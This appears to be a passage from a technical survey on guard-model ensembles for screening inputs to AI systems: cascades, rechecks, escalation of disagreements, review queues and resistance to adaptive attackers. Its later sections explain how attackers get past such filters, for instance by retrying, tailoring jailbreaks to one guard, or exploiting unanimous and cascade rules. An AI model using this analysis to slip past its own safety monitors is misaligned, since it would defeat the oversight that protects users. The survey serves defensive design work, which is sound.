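| Small guard alone | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% | 1 |
| Large guard alone | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% | 10 |
| Recheck | 28% | 0.1% | 23.2% | 1.3% | 1.6 |
| Backstop | 2% | 6.9% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 10.4 |
| Band | 12% | 1.2% | 13.8% | 2.1% | 2.0 |

Correlated errors more than triple the backstop's misses. In the recheck, they slightly reduce misses but multiply false positives by 13. A recheck therefore needs guards that wrongly flag different harmless inputs. Nearly all published measurements of overlap concern misses, so they help little in choosing such a pair.

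The band cascade changes least because most of its misses are ones the small guard makes confidently, and the choice of second guard doesn't affect those. When errors are correlated, the cascade does slightly worse than the large guard alone but costs a fifth as much to run. Using a different model family helps less in this design, which may be why developers are content to build cascades from two sizes of one model.

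*Agentic Security* (2026) derives the value of a recheck for automated penetration testing, where a second model judges findings that a first one has scored. If the two models err independently, the evidence from their flags multiplies, as in a weighted vote. In the example, 88% of the inputs that the recheck blocks are then harmful. With the correlated errors, only 37% are, not far above the 31% for the large guard alone.

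### Lowering the first threshold

The operator can reduce the recheck's 28% miss rate by lowering the small guard's threshold. A false positive at the first stage only triggers a call to the second guard, rather than blocking the user. If the small guard's scores for harmful and harmless inputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, it can cut its misses to 5% by flagging 20% of harmless inputs. The cascade then misses between 10% and 15% of harmful inputs and wrongly blocks at most 2% of harmless ones, however correlated the two guards' errors are, and its cost rises to 3.1.

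*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built on this principle. The first classifier screens every exchange with the protected model, and the second checks only the exchanges that the first flags. Anthropic set the first classifier's threshold so that it would flag the vast majority of attacks from the company's internal tests. The second classifier is a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and the first is an internal model about a third of its size, so the cascade doesn't mix model families.

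*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total compute. With c2 = 3·c1, this implies that the first stage flags about 10% of traffic and that the cascade uses about 57% less compute than running the second stage on everything. The full system uses a fortieth of the compute of Anthropic's earlier classifier and refuses 0.05% of production traffic, but these two figures can't be credited to the cascade alone because the system also uses lightweight probes that read the protected model's internal activity.

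### Choosing which inputs to pass on

The simplest rule for a band cascade uses the first guard's confidence, which is the larger of its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". The operator sends an input to the next guard if this confidence is below a threshold θ. Calibrated scores make θ easier to choose, because a θ of 0.9 then means the first guard decides only inputs on which its chance of error is at most 10%.

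But calibration doesn't necessarily make a guard's confidence scores better at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. After temperature scaling, for instance, the same inputs make up the least confident tenth. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), which studies routing between general models, finds that the quality of the ranking limits savings more than miscalibration does.

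Some guards have no usable band. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a guard for images and text, which reasons before its verdict, gave scores of almost exactly 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. An operator could still use it as a second stage, where only the verdict matters.

The operator can also fix a target for r, rank recent inputs by confidence, and set θ so that this share falls below it. This controls the average compute per input but not the error rate. If the traffic becomes harder and the operator keeps adjusting θ to hold r steady, the second guard receives the same share of inputs while more of the first guard's errors go unchecked.

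*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) picks the θ with the lowest error rate on validation data, counting false positives more heavily, subject to a limit on average latency. The first stage is a statistical classifier based on word counts and the second is a 322-million-parameter encoder, so the system contains only one language model. In a live test, the first stage settled 123 of 130 queries, but the cascade took 41.6 ms on average, while the encoder alone took 21.8 ms. The first stage alone takes about 39 ms, so c1 is greater than c2 and no value of r could have saved time.

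A third approach trains a router to predict when the second guard would help. The idea comes from efforts to reduce compute in question answering. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) lists Hybrid LLM and RouteLLM as systems that send each prompt to a small or a large model based on predicted answer quality. A router for guards can in principle catch harmful content that the first guard confidently marks safe, because it doesn't have to rely on the first guard's score.

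### Calibrated Deferral Routing

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, an ICML 2026 paper, tests the confidence rule on ten harm-detection benchmarks with 18 guards from four lines: Granite Guardian, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and GuardReasoner. The paper calls these four model families, but GuardReasoner is built on Llama, so the guards come from three families of base models.

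The guards' calibration errors ranged from 6% to 28% before correction and fell below 2.5% in most cases afterwards. In the main result, a cascade from a 2B guard to an 8B guard had accuracy within one percentage point of the 8B guard's and used 55% less compute than running the 8B guard alone. If compute is proportional to the number of parameters, the 2B guard uses a quarter as much per input as the 8B guard, so it passed about 20% of inputs to the 8B guard.

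The abstract doesn't name the two guards in this cascade. Granite Guardian has been released in both sizes, so they could easily belong to the same family. The result is good evidence that a calibrated cascade saves money, but it isn't evidence for mixing families.

### SafeRoute

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests both a same-family and a cross-family pair. The first guard is always Llama Guard 3 1B, and the second is either Llama Guard 3 8B, from the same family, or Granite Guardian 3 8B, from a different one.

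Lee and colleagues trained a small neural network as the router on WildGuard's training data. An example counts as hard only if the small guard gets it wrong and the large one gets it right. Such examples are rare, so they had a language model write seven paraphrases of each training example. The router uses the small guard's internal representation of the input at the last token, which the small guard has already computed. Features from a separate encoder worked much worse, apparently because they carry little information about which inputs the small guard is likely to get wrong.

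On WildGuard's test data, the small Llama guard has an F1 of 0.67 and the large one 0.71. A perfect router, which would use the large guard only on the hard examples (5.09% of the data), would score 0.81. This beats the large guard alone because the small one is sometimes right where the large one is wrong. A perfect router errs only when both guards do, so guards whose errors overlap less can reach a higher score together. That is an argument for mixing families, although Lee and colleagues report a perfect router's score only for the two Llama guards.

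The actual router is far from perfect. The table compares its F1 at identifying hard examples, averaged over six benchmarks, with that of forwarding every input on which the small guard's entropy exceeds 0.5 bits (confidence below about 89%).

| Second guard | Same family as the first? | Entropy rule | Entropy after temperature scaling | SafeRoute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Yes | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
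| Granite Guardian 3 8B | No | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

With each pair, SafeRoute won on five of the six benchmarks and lost on OpenAI's moderation data. The cross-family pair's slightly higher score is weak evidence about the effect of mixing families, because F1 depends on how common hard examples are, and that differs between pairs.

The unchanged cutoff probably explains the poor results after temperature scaling, which seem to contradict *Calibrated Deferral Routing*. Scaling makes an overconfident guard less confident, so with the cutoff still at 0.5 bits, far more inputs go to the large guard, most of them needlessly. Tuning the cutoff for each method would give a stronger baseline than the ones Lee and colleagues used.

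With the Llama pair, SafeRoute's F1 at detecting harm was comparable to the large guard's, and it added less latency than any of the confidence rules. With Granite Guardian as the second stage, SafeRoute had a better trade-off between speed and accuracy than the confidence rules on four benchmarks. On the other two it was faster, but some confidence rules improved accuracy slightly more. Lee and colleagues plot the savings as curves and don't give a single percentage to compare with the 55% above.

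The router and a perfect router both called the large guard most often for attacks that use persuasion. They called it least for attacks that append optimised strings of characters, perhaps because the small guard's training data included many of those attacks.

### Small encoders as the first stage

Encoders suit the first stage because they are fast. Zaratiana and colleagues compared their 0.3B encoder, GLiGuard, with guards of 7 to 27 billion parameters. F1 in the table is averaged over five prompt benchmarks and four response benchmarks, and latency is for one input on an A100 GPU.

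| Guard | F1, prompts | F1, responses | 64 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard 0.3B | 87.7 | 82.7 | 26 ms | 73 ms |
| WildGuard 7B | 88.0 | 82.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.7 | 84.1 | 426 ms | 486 ms |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 69.6 | 66.5 | 85 ms | 314 ms |

Running GLiGuard before Qwen3Guard would save time on short inputs as long as GLiGuard passed on fewer than 94% of them. With ShieldGemma as the second guard, the limit is 69%. ShieldGemma is faster than the much smaller Qwen3Guard because it generates only one word, so the amount of text a guard generates can affect its speed more than its size does.

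GLiGuard does worse than its averages suggest on responses to XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmless requests that sound harmful with truly harmful ones. It scored 74.3, compared with 94.7 for WildGuard. GLiGuard also tends to miss harmful requests wrapped in long fictional stories or roleplay. A band cascade corrects such misses only if GLiGuard is unsure about them, and F1 at a single threshold does not show whether it is.

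*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters, with GuardReasoner 1B, which writes out its reasoning before classifying an input. At a 1% false positive rate, LeanGuard catches 44.8% of harmful inputs and GuardReasoner 1B catches 10.1%. At ordinary thresholds they are nearly equal, with average F1 scores of 82.9 and 82.1. So at that 1% rate, even LeanGuard can block fewer than half of harmful inputs without a second guard. Catching the rest depends on where the operator sets the lower threshold and on the second guard.

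Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the reasoning guard's computation. The estimate assumes a full pass over the input for every generated token, but serving software normally stores and reuses the results for earlier tokens, so the saving in arithmetic is smaller. Generating a hundred tokens one after another still takes time, though. LeanGuard would need about a third of the computation of a guard of GuardReasoner's size that gives only a label.

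Reasoning didn't raise the score in Na's tests. The same 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model scored 81.4 whether it was trained to reason before its verdict or to give only a label. A slower second stage may therefore not be more accurate, and an operator should check that it corrects the first stage's errors. LeanGuard followed by GuardReasoner would also be a doubtful pair because, although their base models differ, they were trained on the same 127,465 examples.

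*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) suggests using a 0.8B guard as the first gate and its larger sibling for borderline cases, both built on Qwen3.5. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) instead proposes sending an encoder's uncertain cases to YuFeng-XGuard, an 8B generative guard with a different base model. (The paper also shortens its model's name to GLiGuard, but this is not Zaratiana and colleagues' model of that name.) The 147-million-parameter encoder takes 20 ms per request and the 8B guard takes 51 ms. If the encoder passes on a fraction r of requests, the cascade takes 20 + 51r ms on average, so it is faster than the 8B guard alone only if r is below 61%. Passing on 20% of requests would bring the average to about 30 ms.

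### When the first guard is confidently wrong

All these rules depend on the first guard, or a router that reads it, detecting inputs the guard can't classify reliably. That is least likely with unfamiliar inputs. Chen's word-count classifier was about 95% accurate on the legal and compliance questions it was built for, but 53% accurate on a broader Chinese safety benchmark. Minko and colleagues' encoder scored an F1 of 80 on English prompts but 49 on responses in many languages. The 8B guard scored 79 on those responses.

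Sometimes the first guard's confidence falls as it should, so it passes on more inputs and the operator sees running costs rise. *UniGuard* (2026) tuned a threshold so that its 0.6B guard would decide at least 80% of inputs itself. On three other benchmarks, the guard decided about 75%. A version trained without the paper's calibration method decided only about 40%, so r, the share of inputs passed on, was about 60% instead of the intended 20%.

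An operator watching r won't notice a new kind of attack if the first guard stays confident. Suppose that in the worked example, an attack raises the share of harmful inputs that the small guard confidently passes from 10% to 40%. The band cascade would then miss at least 40% of harmful inputs, but r would hardly change, because 99% of the traffic is harmless. Even if every harmful input left the band, r would only fall from 10.1% to 9.9%.

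A cascade can pass its tests even if escalation contributes nothing. *False Floors* (2026) examines cascades that send each request to a cheap answering model or, if a predictor sees risk, to a safer one. In twelve of the thirteen configurations that met the safety and usefulness limits, the cheap model caused no harm on the test data even by itself, so the tests couldn't show whether escalation worked. An operator of a guard cascade can check this by running the first guard alone on the same inputs and counting how many of its misses the second one corrects.

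### Random audits of passed inputs

An operator can look for confident misses by having the second guard or human reviewers check a random sample of the inputs that the first guard let through. No published work on guard cascades seems to report results from such audits, but the worked example gives an idea of what to expect.

Of a million inputs, 10,000 are harmful. The small guard confidently passes 1,000 of these, along with about 881,000 harmless ones. Auditing 1% of the passed inputs with the large guard raises the average compute per input from 2.0 to 2.1. The audited sample contains about 10 harmful inputs. If the guards' errors are independent, the large guard flags 9 of them and wrongly flags about 176 harmless inputs. If the errors are correlated, it flags about 7 harmful inputs and 63 harmless ones. In either case, people have to sort through the flagged inputs to find the real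 misses.

The audit provides almost no protection, since it stops fewer than 1% of the confident misses. It may not stop even those, because an operator who wants to avoid delays will run it after the protected model has answered.

An audit is useful because it measures confident misses, which the cascade can't otherwise detect. But ten harmful inputs are a small sample. Even if reviewers recognised all of them, the 95% interval would run from about 500 to 1,800 confident misses per million inputs. A rise from 1,000 to 4,000, as in the attack above, would be obvious, but a rise to 1,500 could easily be mistaken for chance variation. Auditing 10% would narrow the interval to about 800 to 1,200, at a total cost of 2.9.

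Uneven sampling can reduce the number of audits needed. The operator can audit a larger share of inputs in languages that were rare in the first guard's training data, for example, and then weight each finding by one over the input's chance of selection to keep the overall estimate unbiased. Confirmed misses are also good training examples for the first guard or the router, which are otherwise trained only on benchmark data.

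An audit by the second guard alone still can't find harmful inputs that both guards miss. In the correlated example, the large guard would also pass about a third of the small guard's confident misses, so an operator who counted only the large guard's flags would undercount the confident misses by that fraction. To find the rest, people must read inputs that both guards passed, and only about 4 in 10,000 of those are harmful in this example.

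## Escalation when guards disagree

An operator can run two guards on every input, act at once when they agree, and send the input to an adjudicator, either a stronger model or a human reviewer, when they disagree. A better judge then decides the disputed cases instead of a vote, and the second guard can catch an input that the first confidently passes, which a cascade would let through. The main weakness is that when both guards miss the same harmful input, they agree, so it never reaches the adjudicator.

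No published study seems to test disagreement between dedicated guards as a trigger for escalation. Most of the evidence below comes from general-purpose models, and some of it concerns content that people disagree about, which isn't necessarily content that guards miss.

### Query by committee

The idea of escalating disagreements comes from research on choosing training examples when labels are expensive. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) train several learners on the same labelled data, look for an input on which the learners split evenly, ask a teacher for the correct label, and retrain the learners with the new example.

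In one illustration, a teacher holds a secret number between 0 and 1, and each query asks whether the secret is above or below some other number. Suppose the answers so far place the secret between 0.4 and 0.6. The learners all agree about 0.9, so asking about it would teach them nothing. They disagree about 0.5, and asking about it halves the interval. With queries like this, the error falls exponentially with the number of queries, while with random queries it falls only in inverse proportion to their number. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, use disagreement between learners to filter a random stream of inputs. They show that two learners are enough for the exponential fall, provided each query yields at least a fixed amount of information.

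A training procedure can skip an input on which the learners agree, because later queries can still correct an error they share, but a guard ensemble has to decide every input. If both guards pass a harmful prompt, it reaches the protected model. Seung and colleagues also assume a teacher who is always right and a rule that the learners can represent exactly, while safety labels are often disputed. Their learners improve with each answer and so disagree less often, and Seung and colleagues list the growing wait for the next disagreement as a drawback. Guards with fixed weights keep sending the same kinds of cases to review. An operator could retrain them on the resolved cases, but training every guard on the same examples might make their errors more alike.

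### The blind spot

Suppose that 1% of a million prompts are harmful. Each of two guards misses 10% of the harmful prompts and flags 2% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that the two guards miss the same 4.9% of the harmful prompts (a φ correlation of 0.43 between their misses) and flag the same 1% of the harmless ones.

| Verdicts | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
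| Both pass | 490 | 960,300 | The prompt goes through |
| Split | 1,020 | 19,800 | An adjudicator decides |
| Both flag | 8,490 | 9,900 | The system blocks the prompt |

Only about 5% of the queue is harmful. If the adjudicator never errs, the system has the low miss rate of the any-flag rule (4.9%) and the low false positive rate of the unanimous rule (1%). But the adjudicator never sees the 490 harmful prompts that both guards miss. Random audits of passed prompts could find some of them, at a rate of about one for every 2,000 prompts read. Agreement to block isn't reliable either, since more than half of the prompts that both guards flag are harmless.

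Two guards with the same miss rate m disagree on a fraction 2m(1 − m)(1 − φ) of harmful inputs. The same formula gives the fraction for harmless inputs, with the false positive rate in place of m. The table applies the formula to the example.

| φ | Harmful, passed unseen | Harmful, in the queue | Harmless, in the queue | Harmful share of the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,800 | 38,800 | 4.4% |
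| 0.2 | 280 | 1,440 | 31,000 | 4.4% |
| 0.43 for misses, 0.49 for false positives | 490 | 1,020 | 19,800 | 4.9% |
| 0.8 | 820 | 360 | 7,800 | 4.4% |

If φ is the same for both kinds of error, a higher correlation shortens the queue without changing its composition. A short queue can therefore mean that the guards are accurate or that they make the same mistakes. An operator who paired two near-copies of one guard would see hardly any disagreements and might mistake that for accuracy.

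The share of harmful traffic affects the composition of the queue much more than its length. If 0.1% of prompts are harmful, the queue holds about 20,100 prompts, of which 0.5% are harmful, and 49 harmful prompts pass undetected. If 10% are harmful, the queue holds 28,200, of which 36% are harmful, and 4,900 pass undetected. Queue length is therefore a poor indicator of a rise in harmful traffic, since it grows by only 40% when harmful traffic grows a hundredfold.

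General-purpose models also make shared errors that disagreement doesn't reveal. If a referral to a human counts as a miss, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus split on 67 of the 560 harmful agent actions in Yang's experiment and both missed 35. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls such cases the shared-error floor. In that study, four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions, though 2 of the 6 turned out to be grading errors. They never all gave the same wrong answer on the 530 mathematics problems.

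*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which compares models that translate software, describes disagreement as strong evidence that a case should be reviewed, but agreement as only weak evidence that the answer is right. The claim about disagreement needs qualifying for guards. In the example, a prompt that splits the guards is five times as likely to be harmful as one in ordinary traffic, but it is still probably harmless.

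### Disagreement or one guard's confidence

In a band cascade, the trigger is one guard's low confidence, which helps only if the guard is less confident when it is wrong.

Hu (2026) tested this in *Safety-Flag*, a study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. The test used about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, and half of the items were harmful. Hu ranked each model's verdicts by the probability the model gave its answer, then removed the least confident ones as if they had gone to a reviewer. The table gives the error rates of six general-purpose models on the remaining items.

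| Model | No review | Least confident 20% go to review | Least confident 50% go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

For every model, reviewing the least confident cases finds more errors than reviewing random ones, but the margin varies widely. Based on these rates, reviewing the least confident fifth would find 57% of the large Qwen model's errors but only 25% of Llama's, compared with 20% for a random fifth. A fifth of all traffic is also far more than most operators could review.

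Hu also tested four dedicated guards, leaving out a benchmark on everyday morality. The score is the error rate on items not sent for review, averaged over every possible amount of review, so it reflects both accuracy and ranking. WildGuard had the lowest score at 6.9%, followed by the Aegis guard at 8.3%, Llama Guard 3 at 9.4% and ShieldGemma at 17.4%. The general-purpose models averaged 14.0%. WildGuard and the Aegis guard had an advantage because their training data overlaps with two of the benchmarks.

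Asking the same model repeatedly is a less reliable way to find errors. Hu drew five answers per item from each of six general-purpose models, and for every model, agreement among the answers ranked errors less well than the model's probability did. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a similar weakness on science questions. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

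A second model can help when the first is confidently wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues that signals from the model that made an error cannot reliably reveal that error on their own, because the model has already committed to its answer.

The pair in the worked example can be roughly compared with a single guard whose review queue is the same length. The single guard also has 10% misses and 2% false positives, and its scores are assumed to follow two normal curves with equal spread. The operator sends a band of scores to review, chosen so that the guard wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts outright and sends another 2% to the queue, as with the pair. About 730 harmful prompts then pass without review, compared with 490 for the pair. The pair loses this advantage once φ for misses exceeds about 0.7, and it requires running a second guard on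 every prompt.

Hu has published each guard's verdict and confidence on every item. Anyone could use them to count the guards' joint misses and compare the two triggers on real data, which would be more useful than this calculation.

### Finding contested content is a different task

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tested disagreement as a trigger for escalation in content moderation. They gave five copies of GPT-5.4 Nano different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and had them judge 1,000 comments from a hate speech dataset. They wanted to find the quarter of comments on which human annotators disagreed most.

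The spread of the five votes ranked a contested comment above an uncontested one 66% of the time, compared with 61% for one copy's stated confidence. Combining the spread with the similarity of the written reasons raised the rate to 72%. People disagreed most about comments for which the copies gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. When all five copies received the same prompt, the combined measure did no better than one based on the reasons alone.

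All five copies share one base model, so the test doesn't measure the effect of mixing families. Fewer than four of the five copies agreed on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so an operator who escalated every such split would review about three quarters of the sample.

Comments that divide human raters aren't always the ones worth reviewing. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) asked a cheap commercial model ten yes-or-no questions about each of 142,658 online comments. The model's average uncertainty on six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, ranked a comment that divided human raters above one that didn't 75% of the time. Ranking comments by how close the model's probability of "toxic" was to 50% did so only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

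When Yadav measured the losses from wrong decisions, the ranking of the two signals reversed. Escalating by the main probability gave lower losses in 12 of 15 settings, and in the main setting, escalating by the narrower questions did about as well as escalating at random. This was partly luck, because the model overstated toxicity. When it gave a probability of 50%, about 24% of raters called the comment toxic, which is close to the 17% at which removing a comment led to a lower loss than leaving it up. Both signals come from one model, so the study does not test an ensemble, but it is a reason to check what an escalation trigger measures.

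### Splits over policy

Dedicated guards also disagree because they enforce different rules. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran three guards on text used to train language models. Cohen's kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but 0.34 and 0.30 between Llama Guard and the other two. On sentences that four training-data filters had all passed, 69% of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy.

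If an operator escalated every disagreement among these guards, they would pay reviewers to answer the same policy question repeatedly. Mapping the guards' categories to one policy before comparing verdicts, as one would before a vote, would avoid many of these escalations.

Guard models can disagree even when they apply the same policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 both applied the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, and usually chose the same label. Two of the researchers examined the cases where the models disagreed, and which model they preferred varied with the type of disagreement. In one example, one researcher accepted both models' decisions and the other preferred Gemma's.

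### Who decides a split

When two guards disagree and a third decides, the ensemble gives the same verdicts as a majority vote of all three but uses less computation. An adjudicator improves on a vote only if it is more accurate than the members on the cases where they disagree, which are harder than average.

In the earlier example where 10% of harmful prompts are hard for every guard, a third guard of the same quality misses 10% of all harmful prompts but 38% of those on which the first two disagree. Yang's published counts also show higher miss rates on disagreements. If Claude Sonnet had decided the 67 harmful actions on which Haiku and Opus disagreed, it would have missed 41 of them (61%), compared with 19% of harmful actions overall. GPT-5.5 would have missed either 14 (21%) or 20 (30%), compared with 9.8% overall. Its exact count depends on an overlap that the published totals don't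 specify.

GPT-5.5 comes from a different developer than the two voting judges, but it was also the most accurate of the four, so this doesn't isolate the effect of family. A third family is still preferable for the adjudicator. Suppose the adjudicator is a larger model from guard A's family and makes the same errors as A. It will side with A on every split, so the system will give the same verdicts as A alone, and guard B will only add cost. Real models from one family share fewer errors than that, but any bias toward A's verdicts wastes some of what B contributes. Errors also overlap considerably across developers, so a third family will probably reduce the problem without removing it.

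Human reviewers have different weaknesses. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared how well people and general-purpose models screen content that advertisers want to avoid. The people were more accurate overall, but Gemini models matched or exceeded their recall in two categories. Even a good reviewer will make many mistakes when most of the queue is harmless. In the worked example, a reviewer who is right 95% of the time would correctly block 969 harmful prompts and wrongly block 990 harmless ones.

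Reviewers may also defer to the verdicts they are shown. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of generated content, guarded against this by having a third person, who had not seen the earlier scores, assess 201 items on which two human reviewers disagreed.

Time is the tightest limit, since reading the queue in the example at 30 seconds a prompt would take about 174 hours. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small content-labelling model, notes that platforms can give careful human review to only a tiny fraction of moderation decisions.

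Yadav's cost rule helps decide which cases to review. If an input has probability p of being harmful, the expected cost of passing it is p times the cost of a miss, and the expected cost of blocking it is (1 − p) times the cost of a wrongful block. Review is worthwhile only if it costs less than both. In the main setting, a miss costs 5, a wrongful block 1 and a review 0.5, so the operator should review inputs with p between 10% and 50%.

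With the costs in the worked example, the rule oddly sends the reviewer the prompts that both guards flag and lets the splits through. A split prompt has a p of 4.9%, so letting it through costs less than reviewing it. A prompt that both guards flag has a p of 46%, so reviewing it costs slightly less than blocking it. Reviewing splits is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than about 20 times as much as a review. The operator can do better by ranking the queue, since a p of 4.9% is only an average. A split in which the more accurate guard raised the flag, or in which its score was high, deserves attention first.

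### While a case waits

Until the adjudicator decides, the system has to either let split cases through or block them. If it lets them through, it behaves like the unanimous rule. In the example, the protected model then receives 1,510 harmful prompts, and a later review can't undo an answer the model has already given. If the system blocks split cases, it behaves like the any-flag rule, and 19,800 harmless prompts wait along with the 1,020 harmful ones.

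A stronger model can usually resolve a disagreement between guards while the user waits, but a human reviewer often takes too long. When a live chat escalates to a human, the user's experience therefore depends largely on what the system does by default, such as blocking the message. Human review is then mostly useful for appeals, action against repeat offenders, and correcting the guards.

The default can vary with what is at stake. An agent's request to delete a database is worth holding because the deletion may be irreversible, while a request to read a public web page can usually proceed. The operator also needs a rule for cases that nobody reviews in time. If the queue grows faster than reviewers can clear it, the temporary default becomes the final decision for most of those cases.

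### Scoring a "review" verdict

Some guards and judges can flag cases for review themselves, and how a test scores these flags can change its results. The judges in Yang's experiment could return "review" instead of allowing or blocking an action. GPT-5.5 did so for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the three Claude judges each did so for between 2 and 17.

Yang scored these verdicts both as catches and as misses, and the choice changed five conclusions:

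| Result | "Review" counts as caught | "Review" counts as not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and each Claude judge | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Joint misses of the three Claude judges that GPT-5.5 catches | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

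Yang describes all five as reversals, although in the last one an apparent advantage over same-developer pairs only halved. Still, each difference favours GPT-5.5 when "review" counts as a catch. It is by far the most accurate judge under that scoring but an ordinary one under the other. A judge that answered "review" to everything would miss nothing under the first scoring.

GPT-5.5's effective miss rate depends on who handles the referrals, and Yang has no data on human reviewers. If reviewers stop a share c of the harmful actions referred to them, the rate is 1.4% + 8.4% × (1 − c). It would be 2.2% if they stopped 90% of those actions and 5.6% if they stopped half.

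## Ensembles against adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker tailors inputs to the deployed defence. The miss rates in earlier sections come mostly from inputs that were not tailored to the ensemble, so they are a poor guide to how well it would stop such an attacker. The best evidence on adaptive attackers comes from a mixed stack with only one guard model and from older work on spam filters and image classifiers. No published study seems to have tested an ensemble of dedicated guards from several families against an attacker who adapts to the whole ensemble.

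### The attacker chooses the inputs

A joint miss rate is an average over a set of test inputs, but an attacker needs only one input that every guard lets through and that still gets a harmful answer from the protected model.

If each attempt at a request gets past the guards with probability j, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − j)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to guards that each miss 10% of harmful inputs, with an input blocked if any guard flags it.

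| System | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 10% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| Two guards, φ = 0.43 | 4.9% | 63% | 99% |
| Two guards, independent misses | 1% | 18% | 63% |

The correlated second guard doubles the average number of attempts needed, from 10 to about 20. The extra attempts help because each failure produces a flag, and an operator who watches for repeated flags can suspend the account. But a low joint miss rate doesn't keep out an attacker who can keep trying. Real attempts also aren't independent. Some requests may have no wording that works, while an attacker who learns from failures may need far fewer attempts than the table implies.

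Results on fixed attacks can therefore look better than they should. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several filters, including Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service, on published jailbreaks for 417 harmful requests. Nearly every type of jailbreak tested was detectable by at least one filter. But the jailbreaks were designed to defeat the safety training of chat models with no filter in place, so the result may overstate how well an any-flag ensemble would do against attackers who adapt to it.

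Unfamiliar prompts alone can change a guard's results. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Qwen3Guard 8B was 91.0% accurate on prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8% accurate on new ones. The gap for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B was only 6.5 percentage points. An operator who chose ensemble members by their benchmark scores might therefore pick the guard whose accuracy drops most on new prompts. Tailored attacks can do even more damage. *STACK* (2026) reports that a pipeline of prompted classifiers let through none of the attacks in one standard test but 71% of those designed to defeat it.

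### What a second family can add

Under the any-flag rule, adding a second guard means the attacker needs an input that both guards classify as harmless and that still works on the protected model. If the guards come from different families, a change that fools one may have no effect on the other, or may even make the other more likely to flag the input.

Other rules impose fewer conditions. Under a k-of-n rule, an attack succeeds if it gets past n − k + 1 members:

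| Rule for three guards | Guards that must pass the input |
|---|---|
| Any-flag | All three |
| Majority | Any two |
| Unanimous | Any one |

Adding a member under the unanimous rule makes the attacker's task easier, because fooling any one guard is enough and the new guard may be the weak one. A recheck cascade has the same weakness, and in a band cascade the attacker only needs a confident pass from the first guard. Under escalation on disagreement, the attacker has to fool either both guards or one guard and the adjudicator.

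A second guard adds little if harmful inputs that get past the first also tend to get past the second. Its ordinary miss rate isn't enough to tell whether this happens, because a guard that misses 10% of the prompts in a benchmark could miss 90% of the prompts that someone had tailored to its partner. The relevant measure is how often each guard catches inputs that already get past the other.

There is some evidence from chat models, though not from guards. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compares 20 open models from three families and finds that jailbreaks tend to transfer between models that represent text similarly internally. Transfer was never low between highly similar models, but it was high between some dissimilar ones. By analogy, two near-copies of one guard would be a bad choice, but choosing different guards wouldn't guarantee much more work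 for an attacker.

The closest comparison of mixed and uniform ensembles under attack comes from general-purpose judges. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) reports that committees with mixed architectures were harder to manipulate than committees with a single architecture. However, the paper names only five models, although its committees had up to seven members, and it leaves the long-term effect of adaptive attackers as an open question.

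### Spam filters and image classifiers

Researchers asked whether ensembles resist attack long before guard models existed. *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2009) describes the case for using several classifiers in security systems as resting mainly on intuition, because nobody had investigated whether such systems were harder to evade. The chapter models the problem mathematically and tests two ensemble strategies on SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter.

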